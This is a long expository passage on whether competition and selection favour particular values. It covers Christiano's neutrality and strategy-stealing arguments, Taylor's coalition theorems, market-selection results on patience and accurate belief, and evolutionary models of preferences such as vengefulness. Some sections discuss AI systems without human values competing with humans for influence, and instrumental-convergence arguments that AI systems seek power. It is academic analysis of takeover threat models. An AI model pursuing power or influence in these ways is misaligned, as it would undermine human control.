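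Shulman also considers wasteful ways of going faster, such as dismantling whole solar systems for fuel. The Eudaimonians would do this too, as long as it increased the resources they could eventually turn into good lives, and would stop once few unclaimed galaxies remained. A probe's goals should mutate far less than an animal's genes, because digital records can be checked against spare copies and corrected. The argument assumes that a settled galaxy is easy to defend, since the Eudaimonians would have no resources left for happiness if defence used everything the galaxy produced.

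### Why history looks different

Animals, states and firms plainly do not all behave as if their goals made no difference. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano gives two reasons. One is that nature has not produced agents that plan far ahead. A squirrel collects nuts because it has drives that make it do so, not because it has reasoned that it must survive the winter to achieve its aims. Since it cannot work out the useful means for itself, selection has to build them into what it wants, and so animals come to want the things that help them multiply.

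Christiano sees something similar in organisations. Those that value growth for its own sake can expand aggressively, while those with other aims find it hard to use growth as a means without compromising those aims. For example, a charity that decided to spend thirty years building wealth before helping anyone might well no longer be committed to helping by the end.

The other reason is that reproduction copies values badly. Parents cannot choose what their children will care about. A foundation can grow only by hiring people, and its values then drift back towards those of the population it hires from. This *value drift*, an unintended change of values over time or between an agent and its successors, can easily cancel the benefit of growing fast. Suppose the members of a small community each have 5% more children than their much more numerous neighbours, but 10% of those children adopt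 the neighbours' values. Relative to the neighbours' following, the community's is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.9, or 0.945, each generation, and falls to about a third of its initial level in twenty generations.

Unreliable copying also limits selection, which can accumulate only traits that pass reliably from one generation to the next. Neither genes nor most institutions reliably pass on a long-range plan for gaining influence. Christiano expected machine intelligence to change this more than anything else, because its makers could directly control the characteristics and values of the next generation.

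If he is right, the historical record doesn't refute neutrality. It doesn't support it either, because the argument is about agents that plan far ahead and copy themselves faithfully, and history contains few or no such agents. The nearest examples may be dynasties and religious orders that held property for centuries, but they too depended on heirs or recruits who could form their own goals.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

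Christiano later put the idea in terms of games and called it "strategy-stealing". The name comes from a proof about board games such as Hex, in which two players take turns to place stones, an extra stone never hurts and no game ends in a draw. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could place a stone anywhere, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy. (If it called for a cell the first player already held, any other cell would do.) Both players would then win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The proof works even if the first player has never seen the strategy, because the game offers both players the same moves with the same results.

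In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano applies this to humans who share the world with AI systems that don't have human values. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much *flexible influence*, meaning influence they can later use for many purposes. The general version is that agents with any values can copy the most competitive strategy and so keep their share of influence. If it holds, a group that starts with 99% of the influence should end up with about 99%.

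In the comments below the essay, Wei Dai asked how an AI that serves its users' immediate wishes could find the strategies of an AI with a fixed long-term goal. Christiano answered that the first AI would not have to observe its rival to copy them, because it would search for good plans by an equally good method. He added that even if it understood nothing about its users, it should do at least as well as a plan that is useful for a variety of long-term goals. The assumption therefore depends on such plans existing, which is the first premise of the 2013 argument. Dai also pointed out that a group could keep its 99% share of influence and then use it badly.

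Jessica Taylor had already worked out a formal version in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. There are n players and an unknown feature of the environment, X. Each player i chooses an action Aᵢ and receives a share sᵢ of a fixed total:

sᵢ(X, A₁, …, Aₙ) ≥ 0, and s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1

The game is symmetric, meaning that if players swap actions, they also swap shares. A player's identity and goals make no difference. Some players form a coalition and try to secure a large combined share whatever X turns out to be.

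Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the expected total, provided it knows the other players' policies. Suppose a coalition has 75 of 100 players, so that k is 4. It divides itself into three teams of 25, and each team independently follows the policy of the 25 outsiders. All four teams now have the same size and policy, so by symmetry each expects a quarter of the total, and the coalition expects three quarters. The coalition doesn't need to know what X is, because if the outsiders' policy suits the environment, the three teams that copied it benefit as much as the outsiders do.

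The guarantee is weaker for coalitions of other sizes. A coalition of 66 of the 100 players cannot form two teams as large as the group of 34 outsiders, so the theorem guarantees it only half. A commenter on Taylor's post argued that no general theorem could guarantee more, because in some games a coalition with nearly two thirds of the players cannot get more than half.

Minorities have no guarantee. Taylor's other theorem uses a game in which every player picks a number and the total is divided among those who picked the most popular one. Suppose there are 1,000 numbers, and 51 of 100 players secretly agree on one at random. Each of the other 49 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching it, so together they expect less than a thousandth of the total. The rules treat all players alike, whatever their values, yet 49% of them get almost nothing. Selection can therefore be neutral between values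 without keeping shares constant. In such a game, the larger coalition's values spread because it happened to be larger at the start.

Taylor also mentions that it is hard to say what copying means, because the best way to gain resources depends on where an agent is. A landlocked state, for example, cannot copy a naval power's shipbuilding. It would have to copy the naval power's method of turning its circumstances into a plan, and Taylor leaves open how one agent could infer that method from another's behaviour.

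### When only luck is left

Real competitors also suffer random shocks, so their shares will move even if their values make no difference. Suppose two states have 70 and 30 provinces and fight a series of wars. Each side has an even chance of winning each war, whatever its size, and the winner takes one province from the loser. The fighting ends when one state holds all 100.

The larger state has exactly a 70% chance of ending up with every province. In each war it is as likely to gain a province as to lose one, so its expected number of provinces stays at 70. It ends with either 100 provinces or none, so the expected number can be 70 only if its chance of ending with 100 is 70%.

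The same reasoning applies to genes, customs or ideologies under neutral selection in a finite population, where chance decides which members leave successors. If every member has the same prospects, a variant's expected share never changes. Without new variants or conversions, chance eventually eliminates all but one variant, so *a variant's probability of taking over equals its starting share*. The same result follows from tracing the final population back to a single founder. Each original member is equally likely to be that founder, so if 30% of them held some value, the founder had a 30% chance of holding it.

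This takes the two states 2,100 wars on average. If we cut each province into ten and let each war move only one of the smaller pieces, it takes 210,000. Drift of this kind is extremely slow among billions of people, though it could have a large effect among a few dozen states.

The starting share matters less when luck affects whole groups at once. Suppose good and bad years multiply each group's entire fortune, so that the ratio between two groups' fortunes typically shifts by about 20% a year, with neither group favoured. A group that begins with 30% of the total then has about a 9% chance of being ahead after ten years, 34% after a century and 45% after a millennium, because the accumulated shocks gradually outweigh the other group's early lead. In both models, knowing what the competitors value would not help an observer predict the winner.

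### Which goals are possible and which are common

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, a related claim from the philosophy of AI, is easy to confuse with neutrality. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that extremely intelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe, both as theoretical constructions and as physically possible agents.

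This claim is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how common they are. People of any height can have any hair colour, but red hair is still rarer than black. Likewise, a brilliant agent devoted to counting blades of grass may be possible even if no process that produces brilliant agents would produce one. Evolution, upbringing and deliberate design all make some goals far more common than others.

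Once goals have arisen, neutral selection on average preserves the mix the competition began with, rather than making it even. If nine in ten capable agents start out caring about their families and one in ten about grass, neutral selection gives no reason to expect a different ratio later.

That changes if agents sometimes convert. Suppose that in each generation 2% of the holders of value A switch to B, and 1% of the holders of B switch to A. If both groups otherwise grow at the same rate, A tends towards a third of the population from any starting point, because the flows balance when B has twice as many holders as A. A bias in how people acquire or abandon values can therefore determine the outcome even when no value helps its holders grow. This is another reason why, under neutrality, starting shares matter only if values are copied faithfully.

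Orthogonality is also compatible with strong selection between goals. For example, agents who want to die tomorrow could be as intelligent as any others, but they would not survive past tomorrow.

### Where the objections apply

Several philosophers doubt that the same means serve nearly all goals. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this idea, *instrumental convergence*, central to the worry that AI systems will seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the leading defences of the idea, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, do not establish a version strong enough to support that worry. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea but thinks it may predict little, because ranking options by how much power they give sometimes requires knowing the agent's goals.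 For example, a missionary and a farmer might disagree about whether a fleet or a fertile valley gives more power. Tarsney considers the idea more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

Neutrality is less demanding than the worry about AI in one respect, since agents need not seek power over everyone else. But they must all seek resources equally well, not just to some degree. A group that grows at 4.9% a year instead of 5% falls behind by a factor of about 2.6 over a thousand years.

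Other objections concern whether agents act on the reasons they have. Crawford suggests that people who care about the distant future may hold back from drastic action because they know how much could go wrong. He also thinks that fanatics may recruit faster in times of fear. In his example, 1% of a population have decent long-term values, 0.2% are fanatics and the rest care only about the short term. With growth rates of 1.5, 1.8 and 1 respectively, the decent group rises to just over 20% of the population and then declines as the fanatics overtake it.

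A reader of the 2013 essay on the forum LessWrong questioned the premise about passing on values, asking why planners with stable values should survive against competitors with short-term plans and drifting values. Christiano replied that a competitor that can't reason about the future seems weak in the long run, and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. The reader answered that the planners with stable values that humans could build in time might be too inefficient to survive against other kinds of minds and organisations.

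In the discussion of the 2019 essay, Lukas Finnveden sorted many of the remaining objections. Some are that spending cannot wait, since people also want to stay alive and sane during the competition. Others are that not everyone can use the same means, because simple goals are easier to coordinate around and easier to check when building an institution or an AI to pursue them. Dai added that a rival might gain resources by methods involving great suffering, which anyone who objects to suffering would refuse to copy. The rest concern Taylor's condition that the total is fixed. A group can threaten to destroy what everyone is competing for, and a small group can leave it to larger ones to protect it.

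## Patience and accurate belief as traits selected under any goal

Even if selection is neutral between founders who want a cathedral and founders who want a forest, it could still favour those who save over those who spend, and those who know what land costs over those who guess. Economists have studied this kind of selection in the most detail, because in markets people's forecasts and savings can be measured and affect how much money they gain or lose.

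### From firms to investors

After the Second World War, critics of economic theory complained that managers had neither the information nor the tools to maximise profits as the theory assumed. Armen Alchian replied in 1950 that managers' reasoning didn't matter, because profitable firms survive and loss-making ones disappear, whether through skill or luck. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote his comparison with a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everybody loafs. On this view, competition removes firms that do worse than their actual rivals, so very imperfect firms may survive. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, concluding that natural selection among firms justified treating them as if they maximised profits.

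Friedman's conclusion can fail when profits are uncertain. In 1999 Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner modelled a firm that maximises the expected value of the dividends it pays its owners over time. Such a firm never keeps more than a certain reserve, so a run of losses eventually exhausts the reserve and the firm fails. Other policies give a firm some chance of surviving forever, but its owners value them less.

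Economists made a parallel argument about investors, which Blume and Easley named the *market selection hypothesis*. Good forecasters should gain wealth at the expense of bad ones until market prices reflect the good forecasts. Blume and Easley analysed the idea formally in 1992. According to Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), they found that if everyone saves at the same rate, investors who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually hold all the wealth in the market. The logarithm measures long-run growth, which also separated the two organisms in Brandon's example. But if nobody follows this rule, the richest investors may not be the best forecasters.

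### How bets move wealth

Suppose A and B bet on repeated tosses of a fair coin. A believes the probability of heads is 0.5, and B believes it is 0.7. Each starts with 100 and divides it between heads and tails in proportion to these beliefs, as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth requires. A puts 50 on each side, and B puts 70 on heads and 30 on tails. The winning bets share the pot of 200.

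If the coin lands heads, A ends up with about 83 and B with about 117. If it lands tails, A has 125 and B has 75. Heads multiplies B's wealth relative to A's by 1.4, and tails by 0.6. One head and one tail together multiply it by 0.84, so B's wealth relative to A's falls by 16% every two tosses on average.

The price of a ticket that pays 1 on heads starts at 0.6, the wealth-weighted average of the two beliefs. As B loses money, the price approaches 0.5. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, point out that wealth moves between such traders exactly as a Bayesian would move confidence between rival hypotheses. The replicator equation describes the same process. Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, derives it for traders with logarithmic utility, where a trader's fitness is the probability they gave to the actual outcome.

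The general theory needs a way to measure how wrong B is. It uses *relative entropy*. If p is the true probability of each outcome and q is the trader's belief, then

I(p, q) = Σ p · ln(p / q)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. This is zero for a correct belief and positive for any other. For B it is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.087. That is the average rate at which the logarithm of B's relative wealth falls per toss, and two tosses at that rate give the factor of 0.84.

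### The survival index

Traders also differ in how much they spend. A *discount factor*, β, is the weight that a trader gives to satisfaction one period later, compared with 1 for satisfaction now. A trader with a discount factor of 0.95 spends a larger part of any fortune today than one with 0.97. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a single number:

survival index = ln β − I(p, q)

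*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) shows that discount factors, which measure patience, and beliefs alone determine who survives in a large class of economies. The result requires complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible outcome at every date, and a total amount available to consume that stays within fixed bounds. In the simple case where each period is like another toss of the same coin, traders can be ranked by an index that combines patience and accuracy of beliefs, and any trader who ranks below another ends up consuming almost nothing. Sandroni had reached a similar result in 2000 for equally patient traders. If at least one of them has correct expectations, only traders with correct expectations survive.

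Suppose A still assigns a probability of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.95, which gives an index of about −0.051. B has a discount factor of 0.97.

| B's belief that the coin lands heads | Relative entropy | B's index | Survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | −0.030 | B |
| 0.55 | 0.005 | −0.035 | B |
| 0.60 | 0.020 | −0.051 | B, very narrowly |
| 0.70 | 0.087 | −0.118 | A |

B can be wrong by ten percentage points and still drive out A, who is exactly right, because B saves more. If B believes a fair coin has a 0.55 chance of landing heads, the price of a ticket on heads settles at 0.55 and never corrects to 0.5.

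Luck can delay the outcome. If A and B have logarithmic utility and start with equal wealth, the eventual survivor has about a 93% chance of being ahead after 100 tosses, whether B believes the probability is 0.55 or 0.7.

Attitudes to risk do not appear in the index. The reason is that in a complete market, traders exchange goods until the following product, multiplied by a constant for each trader, is the same for everyone:

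βᵗ · (probability the trader gave to events so far) · (value to the trader of one more unit)

If A's index is higher than B's, the first two terms shrink faster for B than for A, so one more unit of consumption must become ever more valuable to B relative to A. Total consumption is bounded, so A can't become rich enough to make another unit worthless to A. B's consumption must therefore fall toward zero, and B's attitude to risk affects only how quickly. When B believes 0.7, 100 tosses with 50 heads cut B's consumption relative to A's by a factor of about 760 if the value of another unit is inversely proportional to consumption for both, but by only about 28 if it is inversely proportional to the square of consumption.

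When traders' indices are equal, chance determines who holds more of the wealth at any time. Suppose two equally patient traders bet on a fair coin, and one believes the probability of heads is 0.4 while the other believes it is 0.6. Their errors are equally harmful, so neither drives out the other. By Blume and Easley's result, each will at times hold nearly all the wealth, and the price will keep swinging between 0.4 and 0.6.

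Selecting the best forecaster can also make the market's forecast worse. Suppose the true probability is 0.5. If a trader who believes 0.45 has two thirds of the wealth and an equally patient trader who believes 0.6 has the rest, the price is 0.5. The first trader then drives out the second, and the price falls to 0.45. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that selecting the most accurate trader destroys the accuracy that comes from balancing opposite biases.

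### When worse forecasters prosper

Accurate traders profit from a mistake only if they can bet against it. Blume and Easley (2008) construct an example in which no such bet exists. Two investors save by buying the only asset, which returns 2 for every 1 invested. One of them knows this, but the other always expects 3 and therefore saves more. The realist's share of their combined wealth falls from a half to about 2.5% in nine periods. If there were a ticket that paid only when the return was 3, the realist could sell it to the optimist and profit. Blume and Easley admit that the numbers are contrived, but overestimating returns can make people save as much as patience would, and selection favours saving whatever the reason for it.

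The best-known argument that bad forecasters can survive comes from De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991). In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, they showed that investors who misjudge how variable returns are, but do not affect prices, can earn higher expected returns than rational investors.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and each correct bet returns double the stake. A trader who knows this puts 60% of their wealth on heads and the rest on tails, and gains 4% per toss on average. An overconfident trader who believes the chance of heads is 90% puts 90% on heads and the rest on tails, and gains 16% on average. But after ten tosses with six heads, the accurate trader's wealth has grown by 22%, while the overconfident trader has lost about 95%. Overconfident traders have the higher average gain because a few very lucky ones make huge profits.

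De Long and colleagues conclude that overconfident noise traders can come to dominate the market, with a probability close to one. Most of these traders fail individually, but a lucky few gain enough to increase the group's share of wealth. Blume and Easley think this misuses the law of large numbers. They argue that with any fixed number of traders, each trader's share eventually goes to zero, and so does the group's. The group can keep gaining only if the number of traders is infinite. They add that trading doesn't affect prices in this model. If overconfident traders dominated a market, prices would reflect their beliefs, and accurate traders might be able to profit from their mistakes.

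This reply seems right about the very long run, but competition may end much earlier. If 1,000 overconfident traders each bet ten times on their own copy of the biased coin, their combined wealth should grow by a factor of about 4.4, compared with 1.5 for 1,000 accurate traders. At that point, the overconfident traders would hold most of the money. Irrational traders can also affect prices even when their wealth is negligible, as Kogan, Ross and Wang show.

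In some models, the two kinds of trader can coexist permanently. In Zhang's *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), disciplined traders profit from the errors of impulsive ones, and impulsive traders benefit from the more accurate prices that disciplined traders create. Each type does better when it is rare, and with Zhang's illustrative numbers the disciplined share settles at 37.5%. But Zhang assumes these payoffs instead of deriving them from trades, so the model gives little reason to expect such a balance in real markets.

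In a growing economy, selection can act on wants other than patience. One is how quickly extra consumption loses value to traders as they grow richer. Suppose the value of consuming c is c^δ/δ, so that a higher δ means a slower loss. Blume and Easley find that growth at a rate g adds a term, δ · g, to the survival index. With growth of 2%, a trader with δ of 0.5 gains 0.03 on one with δ of −1, which is more than the 0.021 gained by having a discount factor of 0.97 rather than 0.95. Traders for whom extra wealth soon loses its value have little reason to save when everyone will be richer later. Blume and Easley stress that this effect comes from how traders spread consumption over time, not from risk as such.

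Which belief is accurate may not be fixed in advance. In an example of Norman's, one consumer believes that the first of two states has a probability of 0.6, while the other believes this of the second. The actual probability is 0.6 for whichever state is more likely according to the consumers' average belief, weighted by wealth. If one consumer becomes richer through early luck, that consumer's belief becomes true, and the other consumer usually vanishes. The winner is by then the better forecaster, but only because of that early luck.

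Even with a fixed target, no single method of forming true beliefs wins in all circumstances, because the best one depends on what the learner already knows. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, compare a Bayesian, who weighs a finite list of hypotheses, with a learner who starts without a list and adjusts to results. Over time, the second learner's wealth grows almost as fast as it would have under the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If the Bayesian's list includes the truth, the second learner loses everything, because its shortfall, although small, keeps growing. If every hypothesis on the list is even slightly wrong, the Bayesian loses everything instead.

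### How much patience selection favours

Christiano made patience the main exception to his argument for neutrality. He wrote that patient investors earn higher returns, and that people who care more about the future may have more children in order to influence it. Political actors with distant aims will use their influence to shape the next century's government instead of to win today. He concluded that if selection works efficiently, preferences about one's own fate will eventually lose out to preferences about society's very long-run future.

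The economist Robin Hanson agrees that our descendants will take longer views, and adds in *Long Views Are Competitive* that a longer view leaves people less room to do as they like. Somebody who cares only about the next 24 hours can make art and fall in love without eating or working, and can even betray friends, but somebody who cares about the next decade must keep a job and a reputation. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals can expect to last the year but may not last for decades. Hanson complains that most people who claim to care about the distant future discuss what they want and ignore competition. A reader replied that if intense competition leads to the same outcome whatever anyone does now, people should plan for worlds where competition is weak, because those are the only ones where they can make a difference.

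Biological models favour a moderate level of patience. The geneticist R. A. Fisher, whom Collins (2013) quotes in *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*, compared population growth to compound interest, with each birth as the loan of a life. Children born earlier add more to growth because they can have children of their own sooner. If each woman in one family line has two daughters at the age of 20, and each woman in another has three at 40, then in 40 years the first line grows fourfold and the second only threefold, even though waiting brings more daughters per woman.

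Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, calculated from such considerations that long-term real interest rates should equal ln 2, or about 0.69, per generation, which is about 2% a year. The 2 in ln 2 comes from a child carrying half of a parent's genes. Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, accept his basic approach but show that the 2% rate doesn't follow, because it depends on a particular pattern of transfers between generations that need not arise.

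*The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2009) presents a model in which selection favours discounting the future at the population's growth rate plus its death rate, provided that individuals face independent risks of death. In a population that grows by 1% a year and has a death rate of 2%, the favoured discount rate would be 3% a year. Uncertainty about survival that affects everyone at once, as famines might create, raises the rate further. The favoured rate may also change with age. Rogers expected young adults to be less patient than older adults, while *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* concludes that discount rates are probably high in youth and old age and lower in between.

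Markets and biology select for different degrees of patience because waiting has different effects in each. The traders in the survival theorem live forever, and whatever they consume reduces their wealth, so the most patient trader always gains. A parent who waits may die childless, or leave children who make up a smaller part of a larger population. Selection favours patience up to the point where further delay would slow a variant's growth, and that point depends on how dangerous the environment is and how fast rivals multiply.

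### Whether patience belongs to a person's values

In the survival index, patience can make up for inaccuracy, and vice versa, but only inaccuracy works against a trader's own aims. If B became convinced that the coin is fair, B would want to bet differently, because false beliefs lead to worse results by B's own standards. A may not care that B's savings will eventually far exceed A's, because A wanted to consume early and did so. A's discount factor leads to A's disappearance even though A made no mistake.

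"Patience" covers both an ability and a preference. The ability is self-control, which lets people carry out plans for the future. It helps a miser, a missionary and a parent alike, so it is a general trait. The preference is a low discount rate, which is part of what a person wants for its own sake. Selection for a low discount rate therefore acts on values, but it mostly affects when people want things. Equally patient people could still be saving for different goals, such as a cathedral, a forest or a family estate.

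The timing of a goal somewhat restricts what the goal can be. Someone whose deepest wish is to comfort their dying parents can't put it off for a century. A dynasty, a church or a nation can outlive its members, so people devoted to one have reasons to save that people devoted to their friends don't. Selection for long-term thinking should therefore favour ideologies with distant or impersonal aims, but those ideologies can still vary very widely.

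Selection can also act on factual beliefs. A sect that expects the world to end in ten years has no reason to build up wealth, however patient its members are. A rival sect that had the same values but expected the end much later would save and probably outlast it. An observer who looked only at savings might conclude that selection had favoured patience, when it had removed a false belief.

### What happens to incoherent choices

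Another supposed general trait is *coherence*, meaning that a person's preferences fit together. Suppose a farmer prefers a plough to a cart, a cart to a horse, and a horse to a plough, and will pay one coin for each swap he prefers. If he starts with the plough, a dealer can trade him the horse, then the cart, then his own plough back, leaving him three coins poorer. Philosophers call this a *money pump*, and it suggests that competition should eliminate incoherent people.

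The farmer loses his money only if a dealer notices the pattern, has the goods and returns often enough. The farmer can also stop the money pump by refusing to trade, without changing his preferences. The pressure towards coherence therefore depends on how many exploiters there are and how cheaply they can operate. Alchian's point about the race also applies. If all farmers are equally confused and lose equally to the dealers, none gains on the others.

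Scott Condie (2008), whose result Blume and Easley describe in their survey, shows that some people who violate the usual axioms of rationality can survive alongside rational traders with correct beliefs if total income in the economy is constant. These people prefer known odds to unknown ones so strongly that no single set of probabilities can explain their choices. Condie models them as judging every investment by the worst probabilities they consider possible. When their own incomes are safe, they decline to bet, so they don't lose money to other traders.

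If total income varies, someone has to bear the risk, and the market pays people for it. Traders who keep to safe assets miss this payment and fall behind. Those who accept some risk behave like pessimists with false beliefs, and lose as B did. Condie's result applies when the true probabilities lie well inside the range these traders consider possible. Selection then removes them because they earn too little, without any money pump.

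Coherence doesn't guarantee survival either. Blume and Easley note that traders who follow perfectly rational investment rules can lose everything to traders whose rules make wealth grow faster, even if no rational preference would produce those faster-growing rules. They also show that standard rationality allows almost any forecasts, because some set of initial beliefs would justify whatever predictions a trader makes from one period to the next. A trader who always gives heads a probability of 0.9, even after a thousand tosses of a fair coin, can be coherent and still lose everything.

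Preferences are similarly free to vary. The farmer needs a consistent ranking of the plough, the cart and the horse to escape the dealer for good, but any of the six strict rankings would protect him equally well.

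## How preferences evolve when agents respond to each other

The dealer doesn't care how the farmer ranks the plough, the cart and the horse, as long as the ranking is consistent. Other preferences, however, affect how people treat each other. A merchant may cheat a customer who would never bother to sue, but not one who would spend a fortune on revenge. The second customer's willingness to take revenge may make him richer by deterring cheats, even though revenge itself would cost him money.

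In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a method for studying such cases, the *indirect evolutionary approach*. Most earlier evolutionary game theory gave each individual a fixed action, such as "always fight", and let selection act on the actions. Güth and Yaari put preferences in between:

1. People choose the actions that best satisfy their preferences, given what they expect others to do.
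2. Everybody's actions together determine each person's *material payoff*, which is the gain in fitness from the interaction, as distinct from the satisfaction the person takes in it.
3. Preferences whose holders earn higher material payoffs become more common, because successful people have more children who share their preferences or because others imitate them.

The cycle then repeats with the new mix of preferences. Modellers usually assume that behaviour adjusts much faster than preferences, so at each stage people respond sensibly to the current mix.

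### A taste for revenge

Suppose two people play the ultimatum game with ten coins. The proposer offers the responder a whole number of coins and keeps the rest if the responder accepts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts even one coin, but a vengeful responder would rather both get nothing than accept fewer than four.

If everyone can see who is vengeful, a selfish proposer offers one coin to a selfish responder and four to a vengeful one, since keeping six is better than losing everything. Suppose vengeful people are just as calculating when they propose, and everybody is the responder half the time. Vengeful people then earn three more coins than selfish people when they respond, or 1.5 more per encounter on average. This advantage holds whatever the population's mix, so selection spreads vengefulness until everyone has it.

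Nobody in this example ever takes revenge, because proposers never make an offer that the responder would refuse. The population doesn't become richer, since the average is five coins per person before and after the change. During the change, vengeful people gain at the expense of those who bargain with them. This differs from punishment that upholds a norm for a whole group, because here the benefit goes to the person who is ready to refuse.

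The responder's preference for refusing low offers has to be real. A selfish responder could threaten to refuse a single coin, but a proposer who can see the responder's preferences knows that the responder would gain by taking it once it was offered. Thomas Schelling discussed the value of such commitments in 1960, and Robert Frank later argued that emotions can serve as commitments.

### Why payoff maximisers rarely prevail

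Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove that the advantage of the vengeful is an instance of something very general. They write what a player tries to maximise as

perceived payoff = true payoff + B(τ)

where B is some bias and τ is its strength, which can be positive or negative. At τ = 0 the bias disappears and the player simply maximises the true payoff. If B is τ times the other player's payoff, for example, a positive τ makes the player altruistic and a negative one makes the player spiteful. In almost every game, and for almost every family of biases, some strength other than zero earns its holder more than having no bias would, provided that others can see it. Selection therefore doesn't converge on people who maximise their own payoffs.

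Suppose two villages fish the same lake and sell in the same market, where the price of a ton of fish, in coins, is 12 minus the total catch in tons. If both care only about income, each catches 4 tons and earns 16 coins. Now suppose the people of one village are proud of their fishing and value each ton they catch at τ coins more than its price. The other village knows this, expects them to catch more and push the price down, and so fishes less.

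| Pride (τ) | Proud village's catch | Rival's catch | Loss if the rival had still caught 4 | Gain because the rival catches less | Net effect on income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.07 | 3.97 | 0.004 | 0.136 | +0.13 |
| 1 | 4.67 | 3.67 | 0.44 | 1.56 | +1.11 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

When pride falls from 1 to 0.1, the loss shrinks a hundredfold but the gain only about elevenfold. Fishing slightly more than the most profitable amount hardly reduces income, while any cut in the rival's catch raises the price of every ton. Heifetz and colleagues base their proof on the same comparison. A slight bias has a negligible direct effect on its holder's payoff, but in almost every game its indirect effect through other players' behaviour is not negligible.

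The proof shows that some bias survives, but not which one. In the fishing example, spite would also be an advantage, because it too would make the villagers catch more. In other games, altruism helps. If two partners' efforts make each other more productive, a partner who cares about the other will work harder, and the other will respond by working harder too. How selection distorts preferences therefore depends on what people usually do together.

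The distortion can also make everybody poorer. If only pride varies and selection acts on both villages, pride settles at a strength of 2.4 in each. Each village then catches 4.8 tons and earns 11.52, compared with 16 if neither were proud. By contrast, in the markets where patient and accurate traders prevail, nobody gains by changing what others do.

### When nobody can see preferences

If the rival village doesn't know about the pride, it goes on catching 4 tons. With pride of 3, the proud village then catches 5.5 tons and earns 13.75 instead of 16, because it catches more than the most profitable amount and the rival doesn't cut its own catch in response.

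In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) found that concern about how one's payoff compares with others' can displace pure self-interest when people interact in subgroups and everyone can see everyone's preferences. They also found that when preferences are hidden, self-interest is stable in a large set of environments, whatever mix of preferences the population starts with.

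Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) drew a similar contrast for a very wide range of possible preferences. As Wang and Wu (2026) recount in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, only efficient outcomes survive if preferences are fully visible, while self-interested behaviour is robust if they are completely hidden. The first finding is consistent with the fishing example, in which visible pride makes everyone poorer, because only one kind of taste could vary there. With a wider range, newcomers could fish as the proud do when they meet them, and hold back when they recognise each other. They would then earn as much as the proud in mixed encounters and more among themselves.

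The finding about hidden preferences concerns behaviour, and people with different motives can behave the same way. Someone who loves money and someone who believes that God commands profitable trading may fish in exactly the same way.

Visibility in real life lies somewhere in between. In the coin example, suppose that vengeful people are rare and that proposers recognise them with probability r. A vengeful responder who is recognised gains three coins. One who isn't recognised is offered one coin, refuses it, and so loses that coin. Vengefulness therefore spreads only if 3r is greater than 1 − r, which means r must be greater than a quarter.

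The fishing example has no such threshold, because pride can be very slight. If rivals notice it in only one encounter in ten, pride of 0.27 still adds about 0.02 to average income. Heifetz and colleagues, in a 2003 version of their paper, worked through three examples. In one, people sometimes observe preferences perfectly and sometimes not at all. In another, they observe them with errors, and in the third, displaying a preference uses resources. The biases survived in all three for almost all parameter values. But the benefit may be tiny when preferences are hard to see, and the models don't explain why the signs of a preference should stay reliable. For example, if proposers offered more to people with angry faces, selfish people would gain by looking angry.

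When proposers can't tell which responders are vengeful, the success of vengefulness can depend on how common it already is. If a share q of responders is vengeful, offering one coin earns a proposer 9(1 − q) coins on average, and offering four earns 6. Proposers offer one coin if q is below a third, and vengeful people then become less common. Above a third, all responders receive four coins. Selection then favours neither type, so a population that was vengeful from the start could stay that way for a long time.

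In *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Fair Allocations*, Huck and Oechssler (1998) found an exception. Even in anonymous bargaining, a preference for punishing unfair offers succeeds if people interact in small groups, and it leads them to split the money equally almost every time. They suggest this explains why many proposers in experiments make fair offers and responders systematically reject unfair ones. The equal splits in their model do not come from true fairness or altruism.

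The coin example shows how a small group can have this effect. Suppose a group of three has one vengeful member and two selfish ones. Each member bargains equally often with each of the others in both roles, and they all know how many of the group are vengeful but not who. Each selfish member faces two others, one of them vengeful, and so offers four coins. The vengeful member knows that both of the others are selfish and offers one. The vengeful member averages 6.5 coins per bargain, and the selfish members average 4.25.

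In a group of four selfish members and one vengeful member, the selfish members risk offering only one coin. The vengeful member refuses these offers, losing one coin each time but depriving the proposer of nine. The vengeful member averages 4.5 coins and the others about 3.9, whereas all five would have averaged 5 if none had been vengeful. Vengefulness therefore spreads within the group while making the group poorer than its neighbours. Whether it spreads further depends on whether selection acts mainly within groups or between them.

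### When like meets like

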